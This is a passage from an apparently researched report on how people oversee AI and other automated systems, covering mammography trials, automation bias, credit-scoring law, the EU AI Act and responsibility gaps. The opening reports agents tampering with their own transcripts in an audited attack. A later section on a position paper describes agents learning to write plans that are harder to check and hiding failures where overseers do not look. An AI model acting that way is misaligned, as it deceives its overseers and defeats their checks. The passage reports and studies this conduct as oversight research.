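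People can fix most of this by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts. If they read 100 of the 575, they would find about 14 bad ones. That suggests about 80 bad transcripts among all the flags and, at a catch rate of 80%, about 100 overall. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%, but the estimate no longer depends on the false alarm rate. Without the auditor, a random sample of 100 transcripts would contain one bad one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

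METR estimates that roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and a few dozen mistakes by the AI analysts would hardly change that number. The definition of misconduct can affect an estimate more than such errors do. Using a strict definition, the analysts found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

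METR's finding that no agent tried to alert a person is less secure, because a single missed case would make it false. The AI search produced ten possible examples of agents at least considering an alert. Between three and six were genuine, and none of those agents sent one. If one agent had sent an alert and the search had an 80% chance of finding it, the investigators would have had a 20% chance of missing it. They could reduce that risk without a better auditor by asking the people at OpenAI and Hugging Face who would have received the alert.

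## Doctors who decide after an AI has sorted the X-rays

METR's investigators mostly read what an AI had selected for them, and they had no record of the correct answers to their most important questions. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer can also decide after an AI has sorted their cases, but a cancer registry eventually shows which women had the disease. The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI.

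### One reader or two

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. They either find no suspicion of cancer or *recall* the woman for further tests. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Their own programme had been finding about 5 per 1,000, so the second reader, who doubles the reading work, might account for one cancer in eleven.

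A second radiologist's reading is more useful when it is independent of the first. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which makes it easier for both to make the same mistake.

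The trial's AI, a program called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The program could not clear a woman by itself, and when it failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The table shows the results of this sorting for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

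| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading of the lowest group would have taken 30,464 more readings and probably found very few extra cancers. But the table counts only the cancers that radiologists found. A cancer that the AI scored low and the radiologist overlooked could only appear later, as an *interval cancer*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

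### Cancers found and cancers missed

Sixteen radiologists read mammograms for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported what it missed.

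| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened than screening without it, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. If a radiologist reads fifty mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the drop in readings saves about 970 hours of work.

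The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, since the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. In a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues say they did not design the trial to show a reduction.

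The last row of the table probably makes the AI look better than it is. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared during the follow-up. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so unless the difference was due to chance, most of the other 65 would probably have surfaced later or never. Finding such cancers early can save lives if they are dangerous, but leads to pointless treatment if they are harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and screening with AI did not find more of the low-grade early growths that are most likely to be harmless. This is reassuring, but researchers will need results from later screening rounds to know how much the women benefited.

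The results also apply to only one version of one program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) found that an update to a commercial screening model raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

### What the radiologist answered for

In the AI group, the radiologist could see the risk score from the start, both in the list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologist was told to read the image without the marks and turn them on only at the end. She then chose recall or no suspicion of cancer, or asked for a consensus meeting. Because she had examined the X-ray herself, she could explain her verdict on it without having to explain the AI.

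About 92% of the mammograms had only one reader, who could not count on a colleague to notice what she missed. Consensus meetings were about as common in the AI group (3.8% of cases) as in the other group (3.7%), although Lång and colleagues had worried that single reading would make radiologists anxious and lead to more meetings.

The radiologists often overruled the program. It flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled about 255 of the 655 women, or 38.9%.

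Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readers. They expected radiologists to overlook fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low risk. This works well if the scores are usually right. The danger is that a mammogram showing cancer gets a score of 2, and the only radiologist who reads it expects to find nothing.

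The researchers could find out when this went wrong because they matched the women to the regional cancer registry and checked the patient records and pathology reports of everyone the radiologists had recalled. They could also count the cancers that screening had missed, because they had two years of follow-up. A hospital with such records can trace a missed cancer back to an image, a score and a radiologist.

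### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

MASAI measured the effect of the whole procedure, so the AI may have worsened some decisions while improving more of them. To isolate automation bias, researchers deliberately give radiologists wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The AI was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, according to a review called *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The table shows the share of ratings that were correct, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

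| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy might never notice this. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, these radiologists would be right in 80.5% of all cases, less than two points below their accuracy with a perfect AI. The drop comes from the few cases where the AI is wrong, which are the main reason to have a radiologist check it.

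*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The study is small, but each reader assessed the same scans both ways, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

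Readers can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) looked at second readers who followed either an AI or a radiologist. They had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first reading if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

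These experiments may overstate automation bias in real screening. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong 30% of the time, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch said that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. The MASAI radiologists were deciding about real patients, which may be one reason false alarms did not increase.

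However, Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more. Greater trust helps when the AI is right, but it also makes radiologists less likely to catch its mistakes.

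### Endoscopists on days without AI

People may also become worse at doing the work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

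The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after this change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them (226 of 795) before the change and 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the fall in the detection rate. The study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, an outside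 expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier 28.4%. If they had only come to depend on the AI, turning it on should have restored their old performance. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that something besides dependence had changed.

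A later study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Inexperienced doctors found polyps more often while they had the AI, but the gain did not clearly last.

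Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their study also can't rule out a substantial loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

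Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. An overseer has to do her own work while judging the agent's plans, commands and reasoning, which arrive faster than she can read them. Most approvals are routine, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. One result is approval fatigue among programmers.

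The agent also takes over the work that kept her skills fresh, and a newcomer may never learn them. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare times she has to intervene.

Training could make the problem worse. Suppose tired reviewers approve 95% of plans that come with a short, confident summary and 80% of plans that list the risks. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success, training will favour the confident summaries even when the plans are equally risky. The agent then learns to write plans that reviewers approve more often but find harder to check, though nobody intended this.

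Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI or from programmers' own accounts. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect the problem to be harder with agents, but it doesn't show how much skill overseers lose or how quickly.

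They propose six groups of remedies. MASAI used versions of most of them, although its designers had other reasons for doing so.

| Remedy | Example from Mitchell and colleagues | Nearest equivalent in MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view before seeing the AI's | Radiologists read the image before turning on the marks, but they knew the score |
| Choice of decisions | Save human attention for cases that need judgement | Only the riskiest images got a second reader |
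| Monitoring | Plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches | The registry revealed missed cancers |
| Practice | Do the task regularly without AI | The die assigned about half of all sessions to reading without AI |
| Scheduling | Rotate people between assisted and unassisted work | The die did this too |
| Roles | Choose overseers with the right expertise | Single reading of AI-sorted images required more than two years' experience |

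MASAI also provides a rough test of whether working with AI erodes radiologists' skill. If it had, they should have found fewer cancers in the sessions without AI. They found 5.0 per 1,000 women, in line with the programme's earlier rate of about 5. Budzyń and colleagues warn that such a decline could make AI look better than it is in trials where the same doctors work both with and without it, but MASAI shows no sign of one. However, the trial enrolled women for only twenty months, and the radiologists kept practising without AI throughout, which they would not do at a hospital that used AI for every mammogram. The result therefore supports the remedies more than it counts against the argument that AI erodes skill.

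The trial also lacked the feedback loop. Transpara's developers had trained the program partly on biopsy-confirmed cancers, and the trial used the same version throughout, so the program could not adapt to what a tired radiologist would accept.

The remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Extra questions and breaks also use up some of the time that companies hope to save by using agents.

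### What the overseers of agents lack

In MASAI, the AI decided whether one person or two would look at an image. With Claude Code's auto mode or Codex's Auto-review, the choice is usually between one person and none. This explains much of why MASAI cut human readings by a little under half, while Auto-review spares the user nearly all interruptions. A radiologist who clears a woman can answer for that decision because she has seen the X-ray. The user of a coding agent can answer for choosing the reviewer and its rules, but not in the same way for an action she never saw.

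Overseers of agents also rarely learn the true outcome, whereas most dangerous cancers eventually cause symptoms and a registry records the diagnosis. A deleted database is soon obvious, but a copied password or a subtle weakness in a program may go unnoticed for years, and no register links such harms to the approvals that allowed them. Planting errors for reviewers to find can partly make up for this by giving an estimate of how often they miss real ones. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 planted errors, her estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and real errors may be harder to spot.

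A random comparison would be much easier to arrange. A company could randomly assign sessions to human approval or to an AI reviewer, as MASAI did with women. This would avoid the weakness in Anthropic's figures on real sessions, where users had chosen their own mode. A company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day would have 100,000 cases in ten days, but it would be difficult to find out which of those actions were harmful.

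Radiologists also have the advantage that tumours don't adapt to whoever is looking for them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas. A miss rate measured on accidental failures would then underestimate how often the overseer misses deliberate ones.

Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment in MASAI and the publication of the interval cancer results. A company that replaces its agent's model every few months can't wait that long for evidence this good, so it would have to rely on quicker tests, such as planted errors, and repeat them with each new model.

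## The SCHUFA ruling and the law on human decisions that follow a machine's

A bank employee who receives a credit score usually sees little more than the number and can't easily check it, because the company that calculated it keeps the method secret. If the bank then refuses a loan, the applicant may find that neither company will take responsibility for the refusal. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

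### A €5,000 loan

In July 2018 a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. The bank obtained a score of 85.96% for her from SCHUFA, a private company that holds records on about 68 million people. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to meet a commitment such as repaying a loan, based on how a group of people with similar characteristics has behaved. TeamBank treated 85.96% as a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned OQ down, although SCHUFA had no record of her failing to pay, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

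OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but refused to say which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. TeamBank said the score was one factor among many, including income and debts. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU who had made the decision.

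### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Someone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

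Three conditions have to be met before Article 22 applies, and the CJEU found all three in OQ's case:

1. There must be a decision. The court gave this word a broad meaning, which includes the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

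The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee may still sign the refusal, but the court counts the earlier scoring as the decision, so her signature doesn't make that decision any less automated.

The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A single company that both scored OQ and refused her the loan would have owed her an explanation, so she would have lost that right only because two companies had divided the work. The lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this "organised irresponsibility" in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026).

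### Proving that the score decided

The third condition depends on how a bank actually uses the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that this factual finding is what makes the score a decision. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, noted that the court had not explained when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove that it had.

German courts then disagreed about how much proof of the score's influence was needed. As PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes, a court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. A court in Bayreuth presumed that it was decisive unless SCHUFA showed otherwise, and awarded the applicant €3,000. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the individual refusal, and applicants lost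 because they couldn't supply it without access to the bank's internal records.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, made it much easier for applicants to prove that a score was decisive. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), an applicant now only has to show that the agency sent a company her score and that the company made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless the agency rebuts this. SCHUFA's side reasonably argued that banking law already obliges banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The court replied that this duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

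SCHUFA formally won. The higher court set aside four judgments against it and sent the cases back to Dresden, so for now SCHUFA doesn't have to give the claimants more information (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed anyone. The higher court disagreed, and held that the right to an explanation depends on an actual decision by a third party. Hubrig objects that people can now find out how the system works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. This may be tolerable for an individual, since the refusal is usually what she wants explained. But it makes individual requests a poor way to find faults before they do damage, so someone else, such as a regulator, has to look for them.

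The law may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Article 22. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for abandoning the article's general prohibition, which allows only limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Germany has added a provision on scoring to its data protection law, in force since 20 November 2026. PayTechLaw describes the draft of the German provision as an attempt to use the exception for decisions that a law authorises.

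### What the applicant can find out

In a second case, C-203/22, the CJEU set out what an explanation must contain (summarised by the court in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. It may be better to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that she would have passed with one credit card instead of four.

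A company that claims a trade secret can no longer decide by itself to withhold the information from a customer. It must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

The Wiesbaden court applied these requirements to OQ's case in late 2025, seven years after her application, and ruled that TeamBank's reliance on the score was sufficient even though other factors had also counted. The authority must now make SCHUFA explain why her data produced 85.96%, starting with the most influential factor. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA had by then announced a simpler score with twelve published criteria in place of more than 250 possible factors, and the judges saw no plausible reason to keep the old one so secret.

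The claimant in the leading case of October 2026 had received a table of scores with ratings from "++" to "–" for each type of data. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, with no explanation. The Federal Court of Justice thought a company in this position should explain how it reached the ratings, how it weighted them, and why the results differed so much.

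However, the court found that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific reliability. An applicant can therefore learn that her four credit cards counted against her, but not how often the model is wrong about people with four credit cards. She can challenge errors in her own case much more easily than the model's miss rate or false alarm rate.

### When an AI's sorting would be the decision

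The SCHUFA ruling concerns credit scores from an outside agency. The analysis below, which applies it to AI triage, is the author's, and the CJEU has not ruled on that question.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. An AI system marks 900 for rejection and 100 for an interview, and a manager signs all the letters. Whether the AI made the decision depends on what happens after it marks the applications and before the manager signs.

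If the manager opens only the 100 applications marked for interview, the AI has decided the other 900. She may have the authority to reverse any of those decisions, but she won't see a reason to without opening the applications. Signing 900 letters in ten minutes leaves her two-thirds of a second for each. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 already require human involvement to be more than a token and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

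Suppose instead that she opens every file and agrees with the AI on 890 of the 900 rejections, or 99%. She might have rejected the same people without the AI, so this rate doesn't prove that she follows it, even though it resembles the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA ruling. The employer could test this by giving a second manager 100 of the 900 files without the AI's marks. If he rejects 97 of them, the marks probably changed little. If he rejects only 60, about 39 of the 100 rejections seem to depend on the marks.

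The CJEU relied on how often a low score led to a refusal and made no such comparison, so an employer might fall under Article 22 in both versions of the example. But the comparison would be useful evidence if a court presumed that the AI's mark was decisive and required the employer to rebut this. A written policy that "a human makes the final decision" would be much weaker evidence, for the reason the German court gave about banks' duties.

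An AI that only ranks the applications may not decide anything, as long as the manager reads them all. But if she stops once she has filled 100 interview places, the people at the bottom of the list miss out because of where the AI ranked them. A triage system with more cases than people can read is likely to make decisions of this kind, even if it never labels a case as rejected.

If an outside company runs the AI and sends the employer only scores, its position is close to SCHUFA's. The supplier knows how the system works but can claim that it only advises, and the employer who makes the decision can't explain how the score was reached. If the employer runs the system itself, it has all the information as well as making the decision, so this problem doesn't arise. Article 22 can still apply, because a token signature doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one.

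Article 22 does not apply to most of the work that AI approvers do for coding agents, because it protects people from decisions that significantly affect them, and a command to restart a server is not a decision about anyone. It might apply if an AI agent closed a particular customer's account on suspicion of fraud. Deleting active accounts from the online shop's database would raise other questions under data protection law, such as whether the company had kept the data secure.

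### The UK's definition of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics.

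The UK definition has a similar effect to the SCHUFA ruling, because the more a manager relies on a score, the harder it is to argue that she was meaningfully involved. However, the law doesn't specify how much time or information she needs, or how often she should disagree with the score. Ministers can settle by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count.

The consequences are also milder than in the EU. UK organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person, let her comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An employer whose manager signs 900 unread rejections would have to provide these safeguards, but wouldn't need one of the EU's three exceptions to use the system.

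The definition, which concerns "the taking of the decision", also leaves open whether an agency that supplies a decisive score, as in OQ's case, has taken one. UK courts may consider the CJEU's answer but don't have to follow it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 mostly gives rights to the person affected, while the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates how organisations build and use AI systems. The Act's strictest general duties apply to uses it classifies as high-risk, which include credit scoring, recruitment and some decisions about public benefits. A system that performs only a preparatory task can avoid this classification, but not if it profiles people. A supplier of AI that sorts job applicants would therefore have trouble arguing that its product only does preparatory work for a human.

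Article 14 applies to *providers*, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

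The AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias, but making overseers aware of it is a modest goal. Even very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when a simulated AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and nothing suggests they were unaware of the problem. Article 14 doesn't require a provider to show that overseers catch a certain share of the system's mistakes, so some companies might offer only a warning in the manual and a short training course.

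The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Like double reading, this check works best if the second person can't see the first one's verdict.

Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. OQ's bank would have had to disclose the use of such a system even if an employee had made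 the final decision.

Articles 14 and 26 together cover most of what Jenkins and colleagues think an overseer needs. Article 14 covers the power to stop the system and the information needed to understand it, while Article 26 covers authority and support. But the Act doesn't set a maximum number of cases per overseer or require deployers to plant errors and count how many their staff catch.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU institutions agreed on a new timetable in May 2026, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. Under the amendment, in force since 27 July, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on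 AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

Even then, most coding agents won't be subject to these duties, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose. A general coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it could delete a database. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a human overseer for an AI that approves another agent's commands, unless that AI is part of a high-risk system.

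### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

Singapore's government addressed AI agents more directly in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations. The framework treats allocating responsibility and designing human oversight as two parts of the same task.

The framework recommends dividing duties among people inside an organisation, such as senior managers, product teams, security staff and users. It also covers outside parties, such as the model's developer and the suppliers of the agent and its tools, whose duties a company can set out in contracts. This division suits AI agents better than a scheme with one provider and one deployer.

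The framework recommends human checkpoints before selected actions, including those that are high-stakes, hard to reverse (such as permanently deleting data or making a payment), or outside the agent's normal pattern of behaviour. The online shop would put a checkpoint before its mass deletion but not before each file edit. The framework also recommends approval requests that are easy to understand, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether human oversight works.

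Fewer and more readable requests should reduce approval fatigue, but a checkpoint only ensures that a person sees the request. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the dangerous commands and still approved most of them. An organisation therefore needs the recommended audits to tell whether a checkpoint is useful or people just approve every request.

Ignoring this advice breaks no rule, although Singapore's ordinary law still applies if a company's agent causes harm. The AI Act's duties are binding, but they cover few of the agent actions for which Singapore recommends checkpoints.

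### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a danger in rules of this kind in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system she could barely control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

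Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled a valve to close. Operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. They received much of the early blame, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

The operator may also have made a real mistake. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers or guard against their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

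A law that requires a human overseer could produce more such cases, because it guarantees that a person will be close to every failure. The table compares how the four sets of rules deal with this.

| Rules | Who owes the duties | What the human overseer gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, which can be the supplier of a score | No direct protection |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | The organisation that decides | No direct protection |
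| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider and the deployer | Training, authority, support, and the means to override or stop the system |
| Singapore's framework | Several parties, by role, on a voluntary basis | Selected checkpoints, readable requests, training and audits |

Before the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 gave companies a reason to create a moral crumple zone. A company that added a person to sign the machine's decisions could claim that the decisions were no longer solely automated and so avoid the prohibition, while the signatory appeared responsible for them. The ruling makes this less attractive for outside suppliers of scores, because a human signature doesn't take them outside the prohibition if the signatory nearly always follows the score. The UK definition has a similar effect if courts take "meaningful" seriously. Both rules protect the applicant, however, and help the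 signatory only indirectly.

The AI Act answers Elish's objection most fully, since it places the duties, and the fines for breaching them, on companies. It also requires deployers to give overseers real authority, but using that authority can take a lot of time. Suppose a bank employee has eight hours to review 400 refusals that an AI recommends, or 72 seconds each. If every reversal requires ten minutes of work and she reverses 5% of the refusals, those 20 cases take 200 minutes, which leaves 44 seconds for each of the other 380. An employee with a daily target would soon learn to reverse fewer. Article 26 might prohibit this arrangement because she lacks "the necessary support", but nobody can be sure until regulators or courts interpret those words.

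An audit of the oversight, which Singapore recommends, could expose the problem if it examined the overseer's working conditions as well as her decisions. A bank that found she missed 80% of planted errors could halve her caseload or discipline her, and none of the four sets of rules clearly forbids disciplining her. Ordinary employment, civil and criminal law mostly determine whether she is personally liable to her employer, the applicant or the state.

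## Whether responsibility can always be assigned

A law can name the person who must answer for an AI system's mistakes, but she may have been unable to foresee or prevent them. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that holding her responsible is then unfair, and that there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

### Machines that learn after the sale

Matthias holds that a person is responsible for a result only if she knew the relevant facts and controlled what she did. With an ordinary machine, that person is fairly easy to identify. The manual describes how the machine behaves, so an operator who follows it can predict the result and is responsible for it. If the machine behaves differently from the manual's description, the manufacturer is responsible.

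No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The mistake may not be a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

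Matthias considered having a human expert confirm each decision a machine makes and take responsibility for it. His example was a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He rejected the idea because nobody would need the program if every copy came with an expert. Auto mode and Auto-review face the same difficulty. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

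Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias (2004) described only one of four responsibility gaps. Suppose an online shop uses an AI monitor that has learned to ignore large deletions because routine clean-ups cause them every night. When an agent deletes the shop's active accounts, the monitor raises no alert.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
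|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The supplier and the shop both tested the monitor carefully, and neither could have predicted what it would learn |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people around her | The engineer on duty can't tell her colleagues why no alert came |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | The same monitor watches a benefits agency's records, and its private supplier won't disclose how it works |
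| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and are able and willing to do it | Before the deletion, nobody at the shop thought it was their task to find out what the monitor misses |

These gaps need different remedies. Insurance could compensate the shop's customers without giving them an explanation, and a complete explanation might show that nobody deserved blame.

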